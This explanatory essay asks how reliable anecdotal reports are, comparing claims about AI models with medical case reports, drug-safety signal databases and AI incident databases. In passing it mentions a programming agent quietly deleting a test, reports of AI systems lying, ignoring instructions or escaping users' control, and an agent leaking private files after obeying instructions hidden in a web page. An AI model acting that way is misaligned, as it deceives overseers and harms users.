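Self-reported gains are now much larger. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value. METR tentatively suggests that they were correcting for the overestimates in the first trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done work that suits AI less well.

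METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. This is reason to doubt the most extreme claims, but it doesn't show how far the typical respondent was wrong.

### Expecting an AI to help

People can also perceive help from an AI that does not exist. In experiments described in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers falsely told some participants that an AI would analyse their webcam image and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. These participants rated their own performance higher than people who expected no help did, but their error rates were not significantly different.

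Evidence on actual performance is mixed. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports a later experiment in which people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even when told to expect it to perform poorly. If that result holds more widely, a user could truthfully report doing better work after switching on a feature that does nothing.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets in three rounds with the same ordinary mouse. They told the students that an AI was helping to control the cursor in two of the rounds. This claim raised the students' expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Their speed, accuracy and scores on standard workload and usability questionnaires did not change significantly, though a study with only 28 participants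 could have missed a small effect.

In interviews, however, many of the same students described the supposed AI mouse as "smoother" or "faster". Several liked that the cursor had sped up, although it had not, and none suspected a deception. Practitioner posts resemble these interviews more than the questionnaires, because the writers describe freely what they noticed, often after learning what was supposed to improve.

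Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, ran a similar experiment with a language model. They offered 365 people in the UK a choice between a model rated five stars and one rated three, but secretly used GPT-4o mini for both. Some participants also saw energy labels, which favoured the lower-rated option. Within that group, people who chose the three-star model rated its quality lower than those who chose the five-star model rated theirs, and reported a median satisfaction of 5.33 against 6.00. The star ratings may well have influenced their judgement, but participants chose their own model, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

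None of these experiments tested a prompting tip or a real change of model version. Still, it is reasonable to infer that someone who adds a phrase to a prompt after reading that it makes answers more careful will be inclined to see more care. Someone who has just read that a model has declined may likewise start to notice faults that were always there. Blind marking guards against both errors.

### Which judgements deserve trust

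Practitioners can probably recognise a wrong answer in their own field, although none of these studies tested that directly. Fifteen of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed relied on domain experts, such as lawyers who checked legal accuracy. In METR's first trial, the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The code they submitted seemed similar in quality whether or not they could use AI, which suggests that they caught many of its faults. Such judgements are most reliable when the answer can be checked, for example by running the program or reading the statute. Without such a check, even people in the same room may disagree. One interviewee described user tests in which the technical staff saw a bug while the user was delighted with the result.

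Regular users can also notice when a familiar tool has changed, as they did before Anthropic confirmed the faults in Claude. But users sometimes report a change when there was none, as the students with the unaltered mouse did, and nobody has counted how often this happens. A report of a change is therefore more credible if the user had no reason to expect one and can show old and new answers to the same prompt.

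There is less reason to trust practitioners' estimates of how often a model does something. None of the studies asked for such estimates, so this is an inference from how practitioners work. Most respondents to the vibe-testing survey did not usually rerun a prompt, so they would lack the repeated runs needed to estimate a rate.

The evidence that people misjudge modest effects is stronger. METR's programmers were wrong about the direction of an effect of roughly one fifth, and the students with the mouse reported an improvement when there was none. Both cases concern people's own performance with a tool, so applying them to the effect of a phrase on a model's behaviour is again an inference. Counting deleted tests before and after adding the phrase is also easier than sensing how much time a tool has saved.

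Even the teams that build the products find it hard to identify the causes of problems. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees struggled to turn the results of their evaluations into improvements, partly because they could not tell whether the prompt, the model, its settings or the software that retrieves documents was at fault. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the tone, the length of the answers or the personality described in the prompt. Outside users have even less chance of finding the cause, because they cannot inspect or alter the system as these teams could.

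## Published case reports in medicine and how many were confirmed

A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug has much the same problem as a team whose chatbot starts to seem patronising. Both have a single case with several possible causes, and they can examine only some of those causes. Doctors have published such cases for almost 200 years, long enough for researchers to count how many of the suspicions were confirmed. Practitioner reports about AI models would probably be confirmed less often, because a doctor usually examined the patient in each published case and an editor chose to print the report.

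### First reports from 1963

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, counted how many published case reports were later confirmed. He was a medical officer at Britain's health department and wanted to know how often a regulator that acted on first reports would respond to a false alarm. He searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals for first reports of suspected drug reactions. He chose that year partly because other researchers had since had 18 years to verify the suspicions.

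He found 52 first reports. Five were deliberate studies of effects researchers already had reason to expect. The other 47 were anecdotal, meaning doctors had noticed something in one or a few patients.

Venning first asked whether each of the 47 anecdotal reports was convincing by itself, given what pharmacologists knew at the time, and he accepted 28. He thought the cause was not in doubt in 14 of these, because the reaction was immediate, occurred where the drug had touched the body, or was already known from another form or brand of the drug. He accepted the other 14 because the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, made sense pharmacologically, or was a rare event that had happened repeatedly. He proposed all six features as criteria for regulators.

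| Criterion | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | 5 | Two patients collapsed after doctors applied a local anaesthetic |
| Reaction where the drug was applied | 4 | Skin lost its colour after local hydrocortisone treatment |
| Known reaction to a new form or brand | 5 | A supposedly safe brand of aspirin caused stomach or bowel bleeding |
| Return on rechallenge | 5 | Patients produced breast milk while taking methyldopa, a blood-pressure drug |
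| Known pharmacology | 8 | Phenoxypropazine damaged the liver, as five related drugs had done |
| Repetition of a rare event | 1 | Five patients who took degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic, developed a rare kidney disorder |

A report could meet these criteria with only a few patients, and 15 of the 28 described just one. Repeated reports of an event are weak evidence that a drug caused it unless the event is rare without the drug. If a million women take a contraceptive pill and one in a hundred would have lost hair that year anyway, doctors could report 10,000 cases that the pill did not cause. But if a kidney disorder normally affects one person in a million, five cases among a million users would be hard to explain by chance.

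The remaining 19 reports met none of the criteria. Venning looked for later evidence about them in textbooks, two literature databases and the health department's files. Seven of the suspected reactions had become generally accepted, including heart attacks from the pill and nerve damage from the antidepressant amitriptyline.

The other 12 suspicions were still unverified. Eight involved rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and no further cases had been published. Venning thought these might be false alarms or real but extremely rare reactions. The other four involved common problems, such as hair loss and miscarriage, which could easily have coincided with the treatment. Doctors later published more cases of hair loss in women on the pill, but he refused to count them as verification because so many people lose hair anyway.

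Among these 19 reports, suspected reactions with a plausible mechanism were confirmed more often. Pharmacologists call a reaction type A if it follows from the drug's known action in the body and type B if it seems unrelated to that action. By Venning's classification, later evidence supported four of the five type A suspicions but only three of the 14 type B ones. The numbers are small, however, and he classified the reactions with 18 years of hindsight.

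### Why 74% and 37% answer different questions

Venning counted 35 of the 47 reports as clearly correct, or 74%, but he had accepted 28 of those on their own evidence. Later evidence supported seven of the other 19, or 37%.

The 74% is an estimate of how often first reports in these journals were right, but it depends on Venning's judgement of the 28. He did not check those reports against later evidence, and he could not have checked the one on phenoxypropazine because the drug was no longer on the market. Some of his judgements were also debatable. He accepted that the antimalarial drug chloroquine had caused one patient's psoriasis because doctors knew that it often aggravated existing psoriasis. The link is plausible, but psoriasis is a fairly common skin disease, and the patient could have developed it by coincidence.

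A regulator who receives a report that meets none of the criteria should start by assuming at least a 37% chance that the reaction is real, since some of the 12 unverified reactions may also be real. Venning concluded that, at worst, about two-thirds of such reports are false alarms, and that regulators could not reasonably act on them without further evidence.

The 74% also depends on the mix of reports. If the journals had published ten times as many of the weaker reports, 190 instead of 19, and later evidence had supported the same share of them, 98 of the 218 reports would have been correct, or 45%. The percentage would have fallen even though neither kind of report had become less reliable. Posts about AI models often come without a rerun or a known mechanism, so the weaker reports' 37% is a better starting point for them than the 74%, if either figure applies at all.

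Some of the weaker reports were important. Two later studies confirmed that the pill could cause heart attacks, but they appeared seven and 13 years after the original report, and doctors did not generally accept the link until the second. Venning wanted researchers to check serious suspected reactions promptly, even if the first report was unconvincing. He also recommended repeating his review on reports from 1964 to 1966, to see whether his criteria could predict which suspicions later evidence would support. His review could not test this because he had used the criteria to decide which reports needed no further checking.

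### Reports from 1997

Loke, Price and colleagues (2006) found a much lower figure in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*. They took 63 suspected reactions from case reports published in five medical journals in 1997, leaving out reactions that were already well documented, and searched for follow-up studies published by 2003. Controlled studies supported only three of the reactions, and 52 (83%) had received no detailed evaluation.

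The follow-up rate was therefore 17% and the confirmation rate 5%. The three supported reactions are 27% of the 11 that researchers had evaluated. The other eight lacked support from controlled studies, which doesn't mean anyone had refuted them.

| | Venning | Loke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the reports | 1963 | 1997 |
| Number of anecdotal reports | 47 | 63 |
| Time allowed for follow-up | 18 years | about 6 years |
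| What counted as support | Convincing by itself, or later verified | Controlled studies |
| Share supported | 74% | 5% |

Most of the gap comes from what each study counted as support. Venning accepted 28 reports without any follow-up study. If he had counted only reports that later evidence supported, his rate would have been seven out of 47, or 15%. Time also matters, because even the link between the pill and heart attacks would have been unconfirmed after six years. Both studies had few confirmed reactions, so chance could explain much of the remaining difference between 15% and 5%.

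The two studies are therefore compatible. Many case reports may be right, as Venning believed, even though researchers formally test few. Some need no test because the evidence in the report is already strong, while others go untested because nobody has the time, money or interest. Loke and colleagues concluded that case reports are of limited value because so few lead to further investigation, but that is more a criticism of the lack of follow-up than of the reports. Follow-up has not obviously improved since. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found no detailed evaluation of any of 56 newly suspected reactions in later articles that cited them.

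Loke and colleagues also checked whether two British drug reference works had added the suspected reactions. Of the 48 drugs listed in these works, the Medicines Compendium had added a warning for 15 and the British National Formulary for seven. In each work, only one of the added reactions had been confirmed. A warning is a much less drastic step than withdrawing a drug, so it can make sense to print one before there is proof. But the two works did not add warnings systematically, so a doctor could not infer from a missing warning that anyone had investigated the suspicion and dismissed it.

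### When one case is enough

A single case can sometimes prove that a drug caused a reaction. Jeffrey Aronson, who worked on the survey with Loke, argued this later the same year with Manfred Hauben. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of reaction that need no further study to establish the cause.

In some cases, doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue or in a deposit. A kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene could not have formed without it. If the stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there, so the case is much weaker evidence that the drug caused the stone.

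The location or pattern of an injury can also identify its cause, as when a patient puts aspirin on a sore place in the mouth and an ulcer forms there. Doctors can demonstrate the mechanism of other reactions with a physical test. If they suspect that a drug makes a patient's skin react to light, they can put the drug on one patch of skin and the same preparation without the drug on another, and compare both patches with and without ultraviolet light. The fourth kind is an infection from a contaminated product or a live vaccine, where a laboratory can show that the organism in the patient matches the one in the product.

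Unlike these proofs, most case reports depend on timing. The patient took a drug and then became ill, which could be a coincidence. Timing can still strengthen a case, especially if doctors give the drug again without the patient knowing whether it is the drug or a placebo.

A stone made of triamterene proves that the drug can form stones, but not how often it does. Aronson and Hauben acknowledge that researchers would still need separate data to measure the risk.

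### The defence of case reports

The broadest defence of case reports is that they can be useful without being individually conclusive. In *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, Vandenbroucke (2001) argues that they are sensitive to new effects but less specific, so they pick up many real discoveries along with many false alarms. Randomised trials are better for deciding whether a treatment works, but someone first has to notice an effect worth testing.

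The history of drug safety supports the claim about sensitivity. In *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (1983), Venning traced how doctors discovered 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. Anecdotal reports were the main source of information for 85% of withdrawals in the 1950s, but for only 35% of the relatively small number since 2000.

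These figures come from tracing important reactions and drug withdrawals back to how they were discovered. They show that most known dangers began as anecdotes, but someone with a new report needs to know how often anecdotes point to real dangers, which the figures don't measure. A withdrawal also doesn't prove that the danger was real, since a regulator may reasonably remove a drug on suspicion if patients have safer alternatives.

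Vandenbroucke relied on Venning's finding that 35 of 47 case reports were correct, and called the predictive record of such observations "amazingly good". He wrote that the 35 had proved correct "after further investigation", but Venning had accepted 28 of them without any. Of the 19 reports that did need further investigation, only seven proved correct. Vandenbroucke looked briefly for a replication of Venning's study and found only two modelling exercises, which suggested that case reports tend to pick up true links when the disease is rare or the drug greatly increases the risk.

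Vandenbroucke also drew a "rule of four" from a review of how doctors discover that workplace substances are toxic. Doctors tend to notice a hazard unaided when one doctor or agency sees at least four cases in a fairly short time and exposure makes the disease at least four times as likely. At exactly four times the usual risk, about three of four cases among exposed people would probably not have occurred without the exposure. Smaller increases in the risk of a common disease are much harder to notice, and Vandenbroucke accepted that finding them takes systematic monitoring.

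In one of his own examples, a doctor in 1888 described aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells, in a young pregnant woman, and lists of possible causes included pregnancy from then on. More than a century later, Vandenbroucke and three colleagues questioned the link. Doctors had published fewer cases than would be expected from a real link, given the huge number of women who had been pregnant since 1888. In several cases, the anaemia neither improved when the pregnancy ended nor returned in the next one, which amounted to negative results on both the withdrawal test and the rechallenge test.

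Critics have argued that case reports can do more harm than good by drawing attention to the bizarre. Vandenbroucke quotes their complaint that "more often than not" later research fails to support the new ideas. He replies that case reports lead to more formal studies, which separate the real effects from the rest. Loke and colleagues' survey, published five years later, considerably weakens this reply, because so few of the 1997 reports had led to such a study.

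Vandenbroucke advises writers of case reports to explain why the observation matters and what they had expected to see, even if they can put only very crude numbers on that expectation. In his view, a doctor who reports something unexpected is comparing the patient with an imagined control group of similar patients, and later research often consists of making that comparison explicit. The same advice would improve many posts about AI models, since a reader can do little with "it now ignores my instructions" without knowing how often the model used to follow them.

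### Propranolol and hydroxychloroquine

A tip that a phrase makes a model more careful is more like a report that a treatment works than a report of a side effect. Doctors who report that a treatment works were hoping for that result, unlike doctors who report an unexpected side effect. Many patients would also have improved without the treatment.

Some reports of benefit have turned out to be right. In 2008 French doctors reported that they had given propranolol, a heart drug, to a baby with an infantile haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, that had spread into the eye socket. The baby was already taking steroids, and the doctors added propranolol only because the heart was pumping too much blood. According to *Propranolol for severe hemangiomas of infancy*, the baby could open the affected eye unaided seven days later. A second baby with a heart problem also improved unexpectedly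 on the drug, and the doctors then gave it to nine more children. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Drug Effective for Severe Hemangiomas in Children* reported that all 11 growths changed colour and softened within 24 hours.

Other doctors soon tried propranolol. *Propranolol for severe infantile hemangiomas* (2009) described 32 treated children, and by September 2010 there were 49 papers in English on the treatment. *Japanese clinical practice guidelines for vascular tumors, vascular malformations, lymphatic malformations* cites a review of reports from 2008 to 2012 covering 1,264 patients. Most of these reports had no control group. In a small randomised trial of 40 children, raised growths disappeared in 4 of 19 children on propranolol and none of 18 on placebo.

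The largest trial came almost seven years after the first report. Léauté-Labrèze, Glick and colleagues (2015) compared propranolol with placebo, and people who did not know which treatment a child had received judged the results from photographs. After six months at the most effective dose, the growth had disappeared or nearly disappeared in 61 of 101 children (60%), compared with 2 of 55 (4%) on placebo. The trial confirmed the first report, in which all 11 children had improved visibly. It also showed that about 40% of children on the most effective dose still had a substantial growth after six months, a rate the first report could not measure.

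Hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, turned out very differently as a treatment for COVID-19. Fortune (2024) traces the excitement about it to a study of 36 patients that French researchers published in March 2020. This was a study and not a case report, but the researchers did not assign patients to treatments at random, and both patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. One expert reviewer, quoted in Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings and is fully irresponsible* (2020), found that the results did not justify any conclusion. The publisher retracted the study in December 2024.

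By then doctors had given the drug to many patients. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised its emergency use in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June. In one group of 1,376 patients admitted to hospital in New York that spring, 59% received it. Further studies without random assignment did not settle whether the drug worked. *The Rise and Fall of Hydroxychloroquine* reports that some studies found a benefit and others found none.

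Large randomised trials gave a much clearer answer. In the British RECOVERY trial, 27.0% of hospital patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days (421 of 1,561), compared with 25.0% of those who received usual care (790 of 3,155). That difference could easily be due to chance, according to the figures in *Current COVID-19 treatments*. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* (Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues, 2021) combined 26 trials with 10,012 patients and found that hydroxychloroquine raised the odds of death by 11% (confidence interval 2% to 20%). It cautions that this may not apply to people treated outside hospital.

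Researchers around the world started almost 700 clinical trials of COVID-19 treatments in the first quarter of 2020, and one in five tested hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. Axfors and colleagues found 146 randomised trials of the two drugs, but two large trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity, supplied about two-thirds of the hydroxychloroquine patients in their analysis. The other 24 hydroxychloroquine trials in the analysis averaged about 140 patients each, too few to detect a modest effect on deaths. Axfors and colleagues attribute the interest mainly to laboratory results, the drug's effects on the immune system, and its availability as a pill with a well-known safety record, so the French study was not the only reason for the trials.

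The sample-size rule explains why small numbers of patients were much more informative about propranolol than about hydroxychloroquine. A trial would need only about 11 children per group to detect a rise from 4% to 60%, but about 7,700 patients per group to detect a difference in deaths between 25% and 27%. In a study of 36 people, a difference of two percentage points is less than one death. Most hospital patients with COVID-19 survived without hydroxychloroquine, so a doctor who gave it would usually see the patient recover. A doctor who saw a haemangioma shrink within a week of giving propranolol had good reason to suspect the drug, because few disappeared within six months on placebo. Most prompting tips are closer to hydroxychloroquine in this respect, because they promise a modest improvement in answers that are often good anyway.

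### How often reports of benefit lead to trials

Supporters and critics of case reports can both cite well-known examples, so such examples can't show how often reports of benefit turn out to be right. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* lists penicillin, ether and insulin as successes that first appeared in case reports or small series. It also lists freezing the stomach to stop bleeding ulcers, and inflatable trousers for patients with severe injuries, as failures that began with misleading, misunderstood or misapplied case reports.

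Neither list includes the total number of case reports it was drawn from. According to the same article, 5 of 51 landmark papers chosen by the *Journal of the American Medical Association* were case reports, while the medical database MEDLINE contained more than a million case reports and added another 40,000 each year. The landmark papers show that a case report can change medicine, but one picked at random is very unlikely to be as important as the report on insulin.

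A count like Loke and colleagues' for reports of benefit would have to follow up every such report from a given period. *The Value of Case Reports in Systematic Reviews from Rare Diseases* did this on a small scale for enzyme replacement in one inherited disease. It identified 11 new treatment ideas in 16 case reports and searched for later clinical studies of each. Eleven ideas about one rare disease are too few to give a rate for treatments in general, and researchers may be more willing to pursue an anecdote when patients have few other options. The confirmation rates of Venning and of Loke and colleagues both come from reports of harm, so neither is a reliable guide to how often a promising new treatment or prompt will be confirmed.

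## Reporting systems for drugs and for AI

The writer of a case report has to persuade an editor that the case is worth printing, but anyone can send a spontaneous report to a regulator. Many spontaneous reports contain little more than the name of a drug and a description of what happened after someone took it. Regulators make up for the weakness of each report by collecting millions of them and looking for patterns. Several groups now collect reports about AI in a similar way, and they have run into problems that drug regulators have known about for decades.

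### How many weak reports become a signal

The World Health Organization's database pools reports from 150 countries. Nobody could investigate them all, so analysts use disproportionality analysis to find events that people report unusually often with a particular drug. One of its simplest measures, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of a drug's reports that name an event with the share for all other drugs.

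Suppose a database holds 500 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It also holds 50,000 reports about all other drugs, and 200 of those mention liver failure.

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 49,800 | 50,000 |

The share is 20/500, or 0.04, for the new drug and 200/50,000, or 0.004, for the others, so

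*proportional reporting ratio = 0.04 / 0.004 = 10*

If liver failure made up the same share of reports for the new drug as for the others, there would be about two such reports instead of 20. The usual 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 6.4 to 15.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The pattern is worth checking even if none of the 20 reports is convincing by itself.

Analysts use shares because they don't know how many people took each drug. A drug with ten times as many users should have about ten times as many reports of every kind, which leaves the shares unchanged. If doctors report only one event in ten, regardless of the drug or the type of event, all the counts in the table fall by the same factor and the ratio is still 10.

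The same calculation would work for complaints about AI models. Suppose 40 of 400 complaints about one model mention deleted files, compared with 100 of 5,000 complaints about other models. The shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5, and the model's popularity alone would not explain it. But if people use this model mainly for programming and the others mainly for conversation, it has more opportunities to delete files. The ratio could then be high even if it were no more likely than the others to delete files during a programming task.

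### Why the ratio is not a risk

The database doesn't record how many people took the drug, so the 20 patients with liver failure might be among 10,000 users or a million. If doctors had reported every case, the risk would be 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, but the reporting ratio would be 10 either way.

The ratio also depends on how often people report other problems with the drug. If the database received another 4,500 reports of headaches and nausea from the drug's users, liver failure would account for 20 of 5,000 reports, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 even though nobody's risk of liver failure had changed. A high ratio can therefore mean that a drug causes one problem unusually often, or that it causes unusually few others.

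Under-reporting cancels out only if it is equal across drugs and events, and publicity can easily make it unequal. If a newspaper story about the new drug prompted doctors to report 40 more cases of liver failure, the count would rise to 60 of 540 reports and the ratio to about 28.

Duplicates also distort the ratio. If the 20 reports concerned only ten patients, each reported twice, the correct count would be 10 of 490 and the ratio about 5. Databases contain many repeated reports because people send updates. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the European database holds 31.2 million reports about 17.9 million cases. *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports* kept only the latest report with each case number, a standard remedy. That removes old versions of a case, but it would still count a patient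 twice if a doctor and a pharmacist had each opened a separate case.

Repeating the analysis in another country's database can help expose such distortions, since a burst of publicity in the United States may not affect reporting in Japan. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends this, but only one of the nine studies of reporting databases it discusses used a second database.

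Analysts can also produce more signals than anyone could follow up. In *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 294 signals for one dose of one drug in 10,963 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors give this dose to cancer patients, so some of the reported events may be effects of the cancer or other treatments.

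### Signals that nobody followed up

Yoon Loke, who led the survey of case reports from 1997, later did a similar survey of signals with two colleagues. For *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, they collected papers that had used disproportionality analysis to identify new suspected reactions. The papers reported 56 signals for 24 drugs. In June 2023 they looked for follow-up studies in articles that cited the papers and in the medical database PubMed.

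They found no study that confirmed any of the 56 signals. One signal had linked antiviral drugs to miscarriage, but a later cohort study, which compares groups of people over time, found no association between them and adverse birth outcomes. The other 55 signals remained unresolved. Other researchers had cited the papers a median of seven times but had not tested their findings.

The follow-up period was short, ranging from about 18 months to six and a half years, whereas doctors took 13 years to accept that the contraceptive pill could cause heart attacks. The sample was also small. By the rule of three, no confirmations among 56 signals is compatible with a true confirmation rate of up to about 5%, which is what Loke had found for case reports. So although the new survey shows that researchers rarely test either database signals or case reports, it doesn't show that database signals are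 less reliable.

Loke and his colleagues argue that this kind of analysis is prone to false alarms because it is easy to do. Anyone can download the data, use an online calculator to make hundreds of comparisons without a prior hypothesis, and publish the striking ones. They cite reviews of 100 such studies, which found that 40% used causal language in the abstract or conclusion, although a reporting ratio cannot establish a cause.

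Researchers have also compared reporting ratios with better evidence, and the results depend on which reactions they chose. One team selected drugs at random and found only a weak correlation between the ratios for 125 adverse effects and the results of systematic reviews. Another found a significant correlation with observational studies, but it had chosen 15 reactions that were established well enough that European regulators had already acted on them. A new signal is more like the first team's cases, because nobody yet knows whether the reaction is real.

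### What happens when regulators investigate

Regulators follow up a much larger share of their own signals. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), published in the *BMJ*, traced 603 potential signals that the FDA identified in its database between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, including 93% of those at least three years old. It acted on 322 of the resolved signals (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label.

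This does not mean that 78% of the suspected reactions were real. The FDA listed a median of only 48 signals a year, so it had probably already screened out many weak ones, and a label can carry a warning before there is proof.

The same study compared the agency's decisions with published research. It found relevant research for 57 of the resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and at least one study corroborated the FDA's action for 17 of those 57 (30%). Either the agency had unpublished evidence, or it acted on signals that needed more investigation. The study could not establish which. The same uncertainty arises when an AI company confirms a user complaint from records that outsiders can't see.

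European figures show how much screening takes place before a formal assessment. In 2025 the European database received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines already on the market. The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, such as scientific papers. Its risk committee assessed 60 "confirmed" signals that year, 33 from the agency and 27 from national regulators. "Confirmed" here means only that a signal deserved assessment. If the 33 all came from that year's 1,201, fewer than 3% of the agency's potential signals reached the committee.

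About 85% of the 60 signals drew partly on the database, so spontaneous reports contributed to most of the cases the committee took seriously. As with published anecdotes, this doesn't mean a typical report is reliable.

Following up individual patients is slower and often inconclusive. *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting* (Filippi-Arriaga, Aguilera and colleagues, 2023) examined 295 suspected drug-reaction pairs at a large hospital in Barcelona. None of the reactions appeared in the drug's official product information when staff reported them. The researchers excluded cases with a more likely alternative cause, then read the patients' records for up to a year after each report.

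Laboratory tests, scans, biopsies and skin tests strengthened the suspicion in 54 of the 295 pairs (18.3%) and pointed to another cause in 13 (4.4%). The tests were inconclusive in 177 (60%), and the other 51 had no tests. Even in a hospital with full medical records, most suspicions remained unresolved.

In 194 pairs, the patient improved after doctors withdrew the drug. Patients were exposed to the suspected drug again 62 times, but Filippi-Arriaga and colleagues recorded only one recurrence, which involved a related drug with a different mechanism. Doctors may have been more willing to give the drug again when they doubted it had caused the problem. Still, improvement after withdrawal is weak evidence without giving the drug again to see whether the problem returns.

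The European Medicines Agency evaluated 18 of the 295 pairs, and eight reactions were added to the product information. The agency also had reports from elsewhere, so the hospital's reports may have contributed to these decisions without being decisive.

### What AI incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit an event, and a leaderboard encourages submissions. By October 2025 the database contained 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its main sources are news stories.

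The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers AI-related news from around the world. It labels an event an "incident" if it led to harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly have done so.

Many of these events reveal little about how a model behaves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The problem was the decision to use the software, not a malfunction. A programming agent that quietly deletes a test is more relevant to alignment research but less likely to make the news.

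A count of news-based incidents is also a poor guide to risk. If a database lists 50 incidents one year and 100 the next, AI systems may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have become twice as interested. Abraham and colleagues argue that researchers cannot use the databases to tell these explanations apart without knowing how much people use the systems and how often they report incidents.

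It can be unclear what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, based on a news story about more than 300 cases in July in which AI systems reportedly escaped users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. Someone counting entries would count all of these cases as one incident.

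The date an incident is added to a database can also differ from the date it happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys 109 entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, and notes that they don't all describe events from those months. A chart of new entries would therefore partly reflect when editors added them.

Public databases also tend to lack the evidence needed to find a cause. Suppose an agent sends a user's private files to a stranger. It might have misunderstood the user, or it might have obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that an investigator would need the agent's activity log and details of the system and its tools to tell which. Because submissions to these databases are voluntary and public, they usually leave out sensitive material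 such as the model's written reasoning. A practitioner who posts a full session log may therefore provide better evidence about a cause than a widely reported incident does.

### Self-driving cars as a test of news-based counts

Public-health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, so Abraham and colleagues borrowed their methods. They corrected the incident counts for reporting delays, divided them by a measure of use where they could, and adjusted for media attention where they thought it necessary. They then tried to assign each kind of incident to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion".

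California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and to disclose how many miles the cars drive. This gave the researchers an unusual chance to check the results. They compared these reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, and allowing for a delay of up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20. The database contained at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. Classifying each series by phase produced matching results in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

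Some of the mismatch may reflect differences in scope. The database included Teslas driven under human supervision and some incidents outside California, while the state's records include collisions too minor for news coverage. But the news-based counts would still have been almost useless for tracking month-to-month changes in the safety of California's self-driving cars.

The mileage data also changed the apparent trend. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues therefore attribute the number of incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. However, the decline was not statistically significant, so the rate may not have changed.

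They argue that experts can get more from the database by reading its entries. From the entries alone, the researchers identified Waymo's arrival on California's roads in 2016 and Cruise's expansion in 2022 and exit in 2023. This was a weak test because they already knew the history, and they acknowledge that the changes they identified were in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

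There is no official record of deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video of real people. The researchers estimated their use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted data showed a lasting rise from March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged. The result held under different model settings, but nobody can check whether it is right without something like California's collision reports.

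A count can also seem more authoritative as it spreads. Abraham and colleagues describe an AI Incident Database blog post that said deepfake fraud had become a standard business model. Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call aggregated individual reporting. It would gather reports about one AI system from the people it affects, look for patterns over time, and lead to action when a pattern met some condition. The organisation in charge could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

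One of their examples is a program that writes up doctors' appointments. Staff would submit the program's text with their corrections and comments, and the hospital might discover that the program often makes mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule. It could then warn its doctors and tell the developer. No single report would reveal the pattern, and the mistakes would probably never make the news.

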